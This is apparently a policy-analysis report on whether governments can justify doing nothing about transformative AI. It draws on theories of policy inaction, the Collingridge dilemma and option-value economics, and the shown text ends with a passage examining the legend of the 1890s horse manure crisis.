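# Inaction as a policy for transformative AI, and historical problems that faded without a solution

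## What it means for a government to do nothing

Policy inaction occurs when a government could plausibly step in to deal with a problem and does not. Political scientists count it as a form of public policy, usually starting from Thomas Dye's 1972 definition of public policy as "whatever governments choose to do or not to do". Some of Dye's colleagues wanted to reserve the word "policy" for programmes with a goal. Dye (2013) replied in *Understanding Public Policy* that outsiders can never be sure whether a government's action has a goal, or what the goal is, but anyone can observe what the government did and did not do. He added that inaction can affect a society as much as action.

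Most new technologies raise the question of when a government can defend doing nothing, and artificial intelligence (AI) has raised it again. People who favour leaving AI alone tend to recall feared problems that went away, such as the horse manure that was expected to bury cities in the 1890s. People who favour intervention recall asbestos and leaded petrol. Both sides are arguing from cases that were more complicated than they remember.

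Doing nothing is also a less natural option for governments than it sounds. Barber interviewed the former British minister Peter Lilley for *‘Do Nothing’: Westminster, Governance and the Politics of Policy Inaction*. Lilley had sat in on meetings at the Department of the Environment as a junior aide in the 1980s, where officials would bring ministers several options. He eventually pointed out that nobody ever listed the option of leaving things as they were, and for a while the department put it on every agenda as "Lilley's Option". His second complaint, which matters more here, was that officials explained in great detail how a proposed scheme would work to ministers who often had little idea how the existing arrangements worked.

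### Five kinds of inaction

In *Inaction and public policy*, McConnell and ’t Hart (2019) gave the fullest working definition of inaction, as an instance or pattern of non-intervention by individual policymakers, public bodies, governments or networks of them, on an issue that falls or might fall within their jurisdiction, where other plausible interventions did not take place. Every government fails to do infinitely many things, so the last clause makes the definition usable by counting only the options that somebody could realistically have taken. A government that lets inflation erode a welfare benefit is inactive in this sense because it could have raised the benefit, but one that refrains from abolishing all social services overnight is not, because abolition was not a realistic option.

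McConnell and ’t Hart sort inaction into five types by what drives it:

- Calculated inaction is a deliberate decision not to act, or not to act yet. A government might let a dispute "ripen" before trying to settle it.
- Ideological inaction follows from a conviction about what the state is for. Jan-Rudolph Thorbecke, the Liberal prime minister who founded the Dutch constitution, held that government had no role in shaping the arts, and kept it out of them.
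- Imposed inaction comes from opponents who can block a measure. In Britain's 2010–2015 coalition, the Liberal Democrats could stop Conservative policies more easily than they could start their own.
- Reluctant inaction comes from a lack of means, as when a recession raises the demand for public services and empties the treasury at the same time.
- Inadvertent inaction comes from not seeing the problem. Before the attacks of September 2001 the CIA was still stuck in a Cold War mindset and did not act on the threat from Al Qaeda.

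The borders between these types are open to dispute, as McConnell and 't Hart admit. When a lobby defeats a reform, the minister who drops it may be acting reluctantly or may have chosen the easiest option. A government that cannot get a bill through also has an obvious incentive to say it is waiting for more evidence. But the case for waiting supports only calculated inaction, not deadlock or oversight, even if the result is also that no law is passed.

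McConnell and ’t Hart see no reason to prefer action to inaction in advance, and they want researchers to evaluate both by the same standards.

### Three situations with one name

In debates about technology, "doing nothing" usually refers to one of three situations. The first is permanent non-intervention, where a government considers the matter none of its business and does not expect evidence to change that. The second is waiting with observation, where it watches and keeps the option to act later, which economists say has "option value". The third is a failure to agree, where many of the people involved want to act but cannot settle on what to do or who should go first.

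Waiting, committed non-intervention and deadlock look the same from outside on any given day, because in each case no one has passed a law. They differ in what happens when bad news arrives. A government that was waiting responds, one committed to non-intervention does not, and a deadlocked one may want to respond but be unable to. AI policy has included all three. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy site, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, described most countries as being in "wait-and-see mode". According to the essay, governments feared driving innovation abroad, and the international bodies that might have removed that fear by coordinating them were not working, so these countries were partly waiting and partly deadlocked.

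Ordinary law still applies in all three situations. Contract, negligence, fraud and discrimination law bind a company that uses a new technology even if no statute names the technology. The Just Security essay holds that most laws can govern most uses of AI most of the time. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a long book on AI governance, similarly argues that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall under some jurisdiction, whereas space travel and the early internet opened unknown legal territory. A government is therefore choosing between existing law alone and existing law plus something new.

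How well the courts protect people depends on the harm. Courts mostly act after someone has suffered a loss, found a defendant and sued. The prospect of paying damages deters carelessness, but less so when the possible harm exceeds everything the defendant owns or when nobody can trace the injury to its source.

Courts also have limited power to review the government's own decision not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, the US Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's decision not to bring enforcement actions. The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies’ Decisions “Not to Decide?”* describes the tension between that ruling and *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which seems to allow an agency deciding whether to decide to weigh only the factors that would bear on the decision itself. In practice, agencies routinely delay decisions for political reasons and because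 they lack staff. Sunstein and Vermeule argue in *The Law of “Not Now”* (2014) that limited resources guarantee agencies considerable freedom to set priorities. An American agency can therefore often wait lawfully, whether or not waiting is wise.

### Transformative AI and the Collingridge dilemma

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky defined it this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Karnofsky meant it to be broader than "artificial general intelligence" (roughly, a machine with the full range of human abilities) or "superintelligence" (one far beyond them). Because the definition depends on the size of the change, a collection of narrower systems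 could meet it. A technology could create large companies and disrupt several professions without causing a change nearly that large. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

The classic account of why such technologies are hard to govern comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the reasoning. Avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown. By the time they are known, other technologies depend on it and would have to change as well. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 anyone could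 easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Seventy years later the harms were plain, but the roads, suburbs and refineries were already in place.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. Because prediction fails, Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Other remedies included keeping several technical options alive and preventing any one of them from becoming too entrenched. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but mostly neglect these remedies.

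Croy found a flaw in the advice. Correctability costs money, and how much to spend on it depends on how likely and how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. In 1908 no one could have said how much monitoring the air for exhaust fumes was worth. Croy answers that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that people can predict their effects to some degree. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma a question of degree rather than a proof. A government has to weigh how much it learns by waiting against how much control it loses.

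The historical record supports the milder reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that societies often bring risks under control even when they start late. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. But the article counts this pattern as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. It also lists the kinds of risk that societies have managed badly, including risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a fair description of general-purpose AI.

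Most researchers who apply Collingridge's dilemma to AI think it fits well. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of expert opinion on European AI policy, suggests that the dilemma is perhaps nowhere more apparent than in AI. Lawmaking is slow by design, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that many risks of generative AI became visible only after companies had deployed it widely. But *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that the dilemma is not inevitable, because it arises from human decisions and institutions, including decisions about how quickly to build a technology into hospitals, courts and power grids. A government that slows this process can give itself time to learn about the technology.

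### Legitimate choices and lucky ones

From here on, a decision not to intervene counts as legitimate when an accountable body makes it openly, gives its reasons, arranges for someone to monitor the problem, and names a trigger in advance. A trigger is an observable event that starts an intervention.

Legitimacy in this sense depends on how a government chose, and a legitimate choice can still turn out badly. Suppose one minister declines to restrict a new pesticide for two years, publishes the reasons, pays for surveys of bee colonies and promises to suspend sales if losses pass a stated level. The choice is legitimate even if the bees then die faster than the surveys can detect. Another minister never considers restricting a different pesticide, which proves harmless. The outcome is good, but the minister did nothing that others could imitate. Legitimacy also doesn't make a choice correct,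 since a parliament can debate a terrible gamble in public and still take it.

The trigger matters because without one, waiting is hard to tell from dithering. McConnell and ’t Hart list procrastination among the ways policymakers cope with pressure. They describe it as continued indecision during a search for more information, which probably feels like prudence to the people doing it. A named trigger also protects against bias in reading uncertain evidence, because deciding beforehand what would count as bad news makes it harder to explain away. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an example of this bias from Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that as long as nobody knows the sustainable catch in a fishery, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate and fleets take too many fish.

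Hindsight also distorts judgement. The European Environment Agency (EEA) asked contributors to its 2001 history of ignored hazards to judge past officials by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The same rule should apply to officials who waited when no harm followed.

### How a problem can seem to solve itself

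Suppose experts warn a city that its coal smoke will make the air unbreathable within ten years. The council does nothing, and ten years later the air is fine. At least four histories fit those facts.

The households may have switched to gas because it was cheaper. This is substitution, in which something else replaces the cause of the problem. Or they may have kept their coal stoves but burned less, bought better ones and moved out of the worst streets, which is private adjustment. Or the forecast may have been wrong from the start, because the experts had extrapolated from two unusually cold winters. Or somebody may have acted without getting credit, such as a factory inspector who spent the decade persuading the largest foundries to fit filters.

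Each history has a different lesson for the next council. Substitution helps only if a replacement is on its way and does not cause worse problems. Private adjustment works only if people can see the danger and have the means to respond. If the forecast was wrong, the council has reason to examine the method behind the next one, and perhaps to trust the forecasters less. If the inspector dealt with the problem, the council's inaction worked only because someone else acted, and a council that overlooks this may abolish the inspector's post.

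That last mistake is called the prevention paradox, in which successful prevention makes the original warning look false. (Epidemiologists use the phrase differently, to mean that a measure with large benefits for a population may offer little to each person in it.) The harm would have been the best evidence for the warning, and prevention removes it. The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima shows how this can happen. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts projected radiation deaths among the public at roughly zero and attributes the low exposures to the aggressive evacuation of nearby communities. The evacuation led to about fifty deaths among ill or elderly people. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that the evacuation killed fifty people and saved none. A smaller evacuation might have been better, but a low count of radiation deaths among people who had left does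 not settle that question.

The paradox is easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can say that the prediction prevented it. The claim needs evidence that someone took preventive action, that the action could have worked, and ideally that places which took none fared worse.

Collections of false alarms suffer from selection bias because people retell ridiculous forecasts, tend to forget warnings that led to effective regulation, and remember warnings that came true as disasters. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen and colleagues (2007) searched the literature and interviewed specialists for cases where regulators had supposedly acted against a danger that did not exist. They found 88 claimed cases and judged four to be genuine false alarms: southern corn leaf blight (a crop disease), swine flu, the sweetener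 saccharin, and food irradiation as a risk to consumers. Among the rest, some risks had turned out to be real, some were still unsettled, and some had never led to regulation. The European Environment Agency's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) suggests that industry campaigns to manufacture doubt may explain part of the mistaken claims.

The figure of four is disputed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the study but objected that its criteria labelled highly uncertain risks "real" without any demonstrated harm. If that objection is right, four is too low. Even if the figure is correct, four in 88 is only the share of claimed false alarms that proved to be false alarms. The share of all warnings that prove false can't be calculated from it, because nobody has a list of all warnings.

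Collections of ignored warnings have the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that in most of the cases in its two volumes, warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The agency looked for false alarms to include in the first volume but found none strong enough. Someone who read only those volumes would think that alarmists are nearly always right.

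### Five questions for every case

Any choice of cases has this problem to some degree, but asking the same questions about each case makes it harder to fit the history to a preferred conclusion. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the agency asked four questions about each case in its 2001 history, starting with when the first credible scientific warning came. This report asks five questions about each of the historical cases that follow.

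1. What did people predict? The answer should include who made the prediction, for what date and on what evidence, since popular retellings often sharpen a vague worry into a precise forecast that nobody made.
2. Who did what? This covers companies, engineers, local authorities and foreign governments as well as the national government that supposedly did nothing.
3. What changed the outcome? Where some places acted and others held back, comparing them is the best way to find out.
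4. How reversible was the harm? A late response can still clean up a dirty street, but it cannot bring back the dead.
5. Would earlier action have helped? The test is what an official could have done with the knowledge and tools of the time, including the chance that an early intervention would have aimed at the wrong target.

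## When waiting is worth more than acting

A stock option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, but doesn't require them to. It is worth something even when using it would lose money, because the share price may rise. Many public decisions are similar. A government that can pass a rule this year can usually wait until next year, when it may know more. Passing the rule now gives up the chance to decide with better information, and the value of that chance is the rule's option value.

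The idea entered environmental economics through land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a stretch of wilderness that somebody wants to develop. If society preserves the land this year and then learns that few people value it, the developer can still build. If society lets the developer build and then learns that people valued the land highly, the wilderness is gone. A planner who expects to learn more should therefore be more reluctant to build than one who simply compares today's best estimates. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". (Environmental economists usually say "quasi-option value", because they already used "option value" for a premium that comes from people's dislike of risk.)

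The argument doesn't depend on disliking risk. It holds even for a planner who cares only about the average outcome, because information is useful only to someone who can still act on it. In their 1994 textbook on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies that spend money they cannot get back, for instance on a copper mine. Such a company should often wait even when the mine looks profitable at today's copper price, because the price may fall after the money is spent.

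### Harms and rules can both be irreversible

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports caution about development, while the copper mine example supports caution about spending. Both apply to environmental regulation, where the two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions", as Pindyck (1998) pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A power company that installs scrubbers to meet a new rule cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to delay the rule. But the delay could also let a lake turn acid, and the lake may never recover.

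Ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses both effects because it treats the rule as a now-or-never choice and approves it if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Sunk costs bias this test toward acting now, while irreversible damage biases it against acting now. Pindyck describes a model by Charles Kolstad in which faster learning about a permanent pollutant means society should emit less today, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. If cleaning up also involves sunk costs, faster learning can mean society should emit either more or less today.

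*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) gives a numerical example in which waiting is slightly better than acting, even though acting passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. A rule costs $2 billion and ends the emission of 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that slowly disappears from the environment. Each ton is expected to do $20 of damage a year for as long as it lasts. In ten years everyone will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. The rule's expected benefits are $2.5 billion, $500 million more than its cost. Yet waiting ten years is better by $87 million, because there is an even chance that the government will never have to spend the $2 billion.

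Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the pollutant disappears at 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, acting now is better by $162 million. If the rate stays at 2 percent but the government can recover 90 percent of the rule's cost by repealing it, acting now is better by $98 million. A rule that is cheap to repeal has much of the flexibility that people hope to get by not passing one, which is easy to overlook in debates about regulation.

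Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty can make waiting more valuable, even when the worst case gets worse. If the damage per ton will turn out to be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. The government adopts the rule in the bad case whether it acts today or in ten years, so the value of waiting comes from the money it saves in the good case. This result doesn't apply directly to catastrophic risks. In Pindyck's example, the government learns the true damage on schedule, and the most harm a delay can do is ten years of pollution. A government waiting on a dangerous technology may not be able to count on either condition.

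### A worked example

A simpler calculation makes those two assurances explicit. Suppose a rule costs C = 40, in billions of dollars or any other unit. C includes both the cost of compliance and the value of the uses of the technology that the rule prevents. The rule eliminates a harm H, which has a probability p = 0.3 of being real.

Acting now costs C whether or not the harm is real. Never acting costs pH on average. Waiting costs

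p[q(λH + C) + (1 − q)H].

If the harm is not real, waiting causes no loss. If it is real, the warning comes in time with probability q. The government then still pays for the rule, and society suffers λH, where λ is the lock-in share, the fraction of the harm that the government can no longer prevent. If the warning comes too late, society suffers all of H.

| Case | Act now | Never act | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
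| H = 100, λ = 0.1, q = 1 | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| H = 1,000, λ = 0.05, q = 1 | 40 | 300 | 27 |
| H = 1,000, λ = 0.05, q = 0.5 | 40 | 300 | 163.5 |

When H is 100, the ordinary test rejects the rule, because the rule costs 40 and never acting costs 30. Waiting halves the cost of never acting, because the government adopts the rule only if it needs it. The quality of the warning hardly matters to the choice between waiting and acting now, because waiting would cost less even if the warning always came too late (30 against 40).

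When H is 1,000, the quality of the warning matters most. Waiting still beats acting now if the warning is certain to come in time, but it costs four times as much as acting if the chance of a timely warning is only half. Waiting is better only if q exceeds about 0.95. The threshold is so high because, compared with acting now, waiting saves 13 if the warning comes in time but loses 260 if it comes too late.

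The example depends on several assumptions, and most of them flatter waiting:

- The rule costs the same later as it does today. The Collingridge dilemma is a reason to expect otherwise. With H = 1,000 and a perfect warning, acting now becomes the better choice once the late rule costs more than about 83, roughly double.
- The lock-in share is small. In the same case, acting now wins if λ is above about 0.09.
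- The warning never sounds for a harmless technology. If it did so 46 percent of the time, the government would buy so many unnecessary rules that waiting would lose its advantage.
- The government acts on the warning. A warning that reaches a deadlocked parliament in good time counts as late, so q measures politics as well as science. Naming a trigger in advance is a way of raising it.
- Nobody can recover any of the rule's cost. This one flatters waiting too. If the government could find out that the harm was unreal while the rule was in force, and get half of C back by repealing it, acting now would cost 26 on average, slightly less than waiting with a perfect warning.

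The calculation also leaves out discounting, which would favour waiting, and dislike of risk, which would favour acting. It assumes that H is finite and comparable with C, which many would deny if H included human extinction. And it allows only one all-or-nothing rule.

Arguments about AI tend to focus on how likely a disaster is (p) and how bad it would be (H). The example suggests that people who disagree about both could still make progress by discussing q. Someone who thinks p is only 0.05 would never adopt the rule at H = 100. At H = 1,000, the same person would expect a harm of 50 without the rule, which is more than the rule's cost of 40. With a perfect warning they should still wait, at a cost of 4.5, but with an imperfect one they should wait only if q is above about 0.22. At that level of harm, someone who doubts the danger can accept a less reliable warning system but still needs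 one.

### Delaying the rule or delaying the technology

Some people use option value to argue for leaving AI alone. Rinehart (2025) does so in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. People often complain of a "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law. Rinehart replies that when this gap widens in a young market, the best response is often to wait. A regulator holds a "real option", meaning an option on a practical decision instead of on a share. It can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it understands what needs regulating.

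Existing law still applies in the meantime. According to Rinehart, the United States has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI. Rinehart also says that companies ask for new statutes mainly to reduce their own legal uncertainty, but reducing it through badly drafted state laws could leave everyone worse off.

This argument is persuasive for the top row of the table, where the harm is moderate and most of it can still be prevented when the news arrives. A biased hiring tool is a plausible example, since a company can switch it off and the people it rejected can sue. The argument is much weaker for catastrophic harm. Rinehart addresses such harm in one sentence, holding that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But detection is useful only to the extent that people can still prevent the harm afterwards. If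 λ is close to 1, a government with perfect detection would know what was about to happen but could prevent little of it.

Using the theory on one side only raises a deeper problem. Rinehart introduces real options by quoting the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who observe that a firm considering a new technology chooses between adopting it now and deferring the decision. If a firm can gain by deferring AI, perhaps a society can too.

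Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out that version in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch once its extra output today outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss depends on how likely a disaster still seems, how soon it would strike, how likely the sector is to be stuck, and how much damage the new technology would then do there.

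Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. In the paper's numerical illustration, the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent. A disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. By the paper's formula, the probability of disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and about 3 percent after 40. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year against 2 percent for the old one, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, and almost 60 if the new technology grows at 3.8 percent.

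Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly when it could do great damage. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth comes with greater potential harm. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less by comparison. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth means that adoption should speed up.

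The forty-year figure is not a forecast or a recommendation. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters, and they ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. Their method also requires the technology to grow more slowly than the 4 percent rate at which they discount the future, which rules out explosive economic growth. The model also includes only one society. Quartz raised an objection, suggested by the economist Tyler Cowen, that a rival nation might build less safe AI during the delay. If so, a country that slows down gives up the benefits of moving faster but prevents only part of the harm.

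Rinehart, like Acemoglu and Lensman, wants to preserve flexibility, but they disagree about whether it is harder to reverse a law or the spread of a technology. Some AI systems are easier to withdraw than others. A company can take down a model that runs on its own servers in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of homework. Once pupils have chatbots, schools may be unable to get rid of them even if they turn out to harm learning. Laws also vary in how easily they can be reversed. Legislators can give a rule an expiry date, but a rule that has created a compliance industry gains defenders.

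A government can delay a rule by doing nothing, but it must intervene to delay a technology, because private firms will not wait long enough by themselves. Only Rinehart's version of the option argument is therefore a defence of inaction. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a firm bears only part of the damage it causes, so it adopts the technology too early. Firms may even adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that harms the public, such as spreading disinformation on social media, can be profitable. As remedies, Acemoglu and Lensman examine taxes on use and a temporary ban in the sectors with the most potential for harm.

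### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Both versions assume that waiting brings knowledge. It may not, or it may do so only because other people are using the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information about a disaster arrives with time, even if nobody has adopted the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows how much depends on it.

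Gans assumes instead that harms come to light through use, so that wider adoption makes it more likely that people will notice them. There are two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the probability of harm were below one third. If adoption is reversible and full use reveals the truth, the planner should accept a probability of up to 49 percent. One period of expected losses is the price of finding out, and if the news is bad, everyone stops. (These figures come from working through the model's payoffs. Some formulas printed in the January 2024 draft contain algebra slips, which do not change the direction of the results.)

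When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn more leads optimists to adopt less and mild pessimists to adopt more. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the risk at 25 percent would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but should adopt only about 78 percent of the way in case bad news comes. A planner who puts the risk at 35 percent would refuse if there were nothing to learn, but should adopt about 46 percent of the way as an experiment. The table gives the general pattern in Gans, where an optimist is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm on average.

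| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; some pessimists adopt faster |
| In the laboratory, or as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

Gans's result is probably the best economic argument for letting people use AI early. It applies most clearly where the harm comes from how people respond to a product. Laboratory tests work for drugs and building materials, but a new social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. Similarly, generative AI in schools may demotivate students at first and help them later, and a laboratory test could easily miss either effect.

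The argument weakens as the possible damage grows, because the experiment becomes dangerous. If the damage in the example above is 30 instead of 3, the planner should accept a risk of only about 6 percent. Learning by use is also unattractive when a test could reveal the same danger before release. For example, a test could show whether a model gives useful help to someone making a pathogen. Gans's planner receives the signal of harm automatically, but governments do not, so a society that plans to learn by use needs people who look for harm. Winter and Bullock accordingly argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments that take transformative AI seriously should make radical efforts to keep their options open.

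### Policies between waiting and acting

Beyond the question of whether to intervene, several economists have asked which kinds of intervention leave the most room to learn. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that regulators first decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a controlled trial, and then use the trial's results to release or withdraw it. This avoids a problem with taxes, which a regulator must set without knowing how risky the developer believes the algorithm to be.

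*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) favours waiting for harm to occur and then making the firm responsible pay for it. It compares four policies for two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful. Liability does at least as well as a tax on the harmful technology, a tax does at least as well as a ban on using it, and a ban on using it beats a ban on researching it. Policies do better the more closely they can follow what people learn. Liability also covers harms that nobody has confirmed yet, because firms take into account what they might have to pay for.

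A ban removes researchers' reason to improve a harmful technology, even when they might be able to make its benefits outweigh the damage. Gans finds cases where society should put more scientists on the leading technology even after learning that it does harm. This result holds only because the damage in the model is a fixed amount, and two rounds of improvement can raise the benefits above it. If the damage would still exceed the benefits after both rounds, nobody should use the technology once they know it is harmful, and Gans accepts that the case for prohibition becomes stronger.

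Liability has the same limit. Gans ranks it first even when firms cannot pay more than the technology earns, but only for moderate harms. Defendants cannot fully pay for larger ones, and a large enough disaster may leave no functioning court. Relying on liability is therefore a serious alternative to a new rule in the top row of the worked example, but it doesn't help much in the other two.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) applies signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to decide when a noisy reading should count as a real signal. A regulator can make two mistakes, blocking a harmless innovation or letting a harmful one spread. Kaivanto multiplies the loss from the first mistake by the probability that the innovation is harmless, and the loss from the second by the probability that it is harmful, then divides the first result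 by the second. If the ratio is very low, the regulator should block the innovation (a red light) without waiting for better science. If it is very high, the regulator should allow it (a green light). In between, the evidence could still change the decision, and the best policy is an amber light, or "wait-and-monitor".

The width of the amber zone depends on the quality of the science. In the worked example, blocking a harmless technology wastes 40, and permitting a harmful one loses H minus the 40 saved on the rule. The ratio is about 1.6 when H is 100 and about 0.1 when H is 1,000. If studies can identify the harmful technology in a pair, one harmful and one harmless, 76 percent of the time, amber is right in both cases by the cut-off that Kaivanto uses for illustration. If they can do so only 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance, the light stays amber for the smaller harm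 but turns red for the larger one. A regulator that cannot expect to learn much should decide on the stakes alone, so poor evidence is a reason to stop waiting here, though people often cite it as a reason to wait.

Kaivanto uses the model to explain regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a firm try out a product for a limited time on a limited number of people. The limits keep the harm from a mistake small enough for the amber light to make sense. But the calculation requires a list of possible failures and the harm each would do. A regulator can draw up that list for a specific medical device. Kaivanto concludes that nobody can do so for the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, because their uses are open-ended, and that a sandbox for them would need some other justification.

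*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026, revised in June) proposes a policy that does not need such a list of uses. In its model, people learn both by scaling a technology up and by letting time pass, because some side effects show only at large scale and others only after years. Scaling up is irreversible. The firm developing the technology may know more than the regulator, and it bears too little of the harm or takes too much of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should set a speed limit rather than a tax, a fixed ceiling or some complicated mixture. The speed limit caps how far the firm can scale up by each date, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in.

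The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has. A firm that wants to go faster has to keep to the cap. A firm that chooses to go slower has usually learned something worrying, and its caution protects the public too. Society therefore does at least as well on average as it would with the regulator running the technology, and the regulator does not need to know what the firm knows or how selfish it is. No other policy in the model gives a better guarantee in the worst case. The cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would not later have reason to abandon, which matters because companies tend to test whether a government will stick to its policy.

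Koh and Sanguanmoo note that going slowly can also allow time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research, and that their result still holds when they include this. Their proof does not specify the limit, which depends on the same p and H as before and on how quickly evidence comes in. The regulator also has to be able to measure how far a company has scaled up and to change the limit before the company reaches it.

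## Horse manure in the 1890s and the cars that replaced it

People who want governments to leave a new problem alone often tell a story about horse manure. In 1894, the story goes, the *Times* of London predicted that nine feet of manure would cover every street in the city within fifty years. In 1898 planners from around the world met in New York to discuss the crisis, could think of no solution, and went home after three days instead of the scheduled ten. Then cars replaced the horses, and the problem disappeared.

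The story is partly true. Large cities did have a serious manure problem, and motor vehicles helped to end it. But nobody has found the forecast or any record of the planners giving up, and city governments did much of the cleaning. The new cars also soon ran on a poisonous fuel, which the American government allowed for about seventy years.

### How the story spread

The Foundation for Economic Education, an American organisation that promotes free markets, published Stephen Davies's *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* in 2004. Davies, a history lecturer from Manchester, gave the story an economic explanation. As cities grew, feed and stabling cost more, so anyone who could replace the horse stood to make money, and inventors such as Gottlieb Daimler and Henry Ford were free to try. Davies concluded that people usually solve problems if they have property rights and free exchange, that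 urban planners would almost certainly have done worse, and that governments should reject the precautionary principle. He gave references for the number of horses in New York and London but none for the forecast or the conference.

The story changed as writers repeated it. *The Great Horse Manure Crisis of 1894* (Sawyer, 2005) repeated it four months later and moved the planners' meeting to 1894. Davies had credited the forecast to "one writer" in the *Times*. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) credited it to the newspaper and added an unnamed New Yorker who expected manure to reach Manhattan's third-storey windows by 1930. The economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner brought the manure crisis to a much larger audience in their 2009 bestseller *SuperFreakonomics*. Their moral, according to Nautilus' *Did Cars Save Our Cities From Horses?* (2013), was that innovation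 solves problems and will also solve any new ones it creates. An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, puts the forecast in quotation marks, as if the *Times* had printed those words, and credits the free market with solving the problem in about 25 years.

Writers still use the story in arguments about technology. In May 2026 the conservative site PJ Media admitted that the forecast and the conference appear to be legends, but still drew the moral, warning against "burdensome regulation that blocks experimentation". Its other examples of disasters that never came include acid rain and the ozone hole, and it partly credits targeted regulation with solving both. *AI energy and horse poop*, on Apolitical, a website for public servants, repeats the forecast as fact to calm fears about generative AI's electricity use. It then calls for new laws, including a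 ban on most uses of fossil fuels, so both opponents and supporters of regulation have used the story. Partridge (2026), in *Market for doom*, makes a similar argument from other failed forecasts and treats the fear that AI will end work as the latest in the series.

### The forecast and the conference

The *Times* rejected the attribution in January 2018. In June 1894 it had printed a complaint about dust and mud in London's streets, but this did not concern manure or predict a crisis. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on a personal website that other debunkers often cite, reported finding no account of the panic that predates Davies's article.

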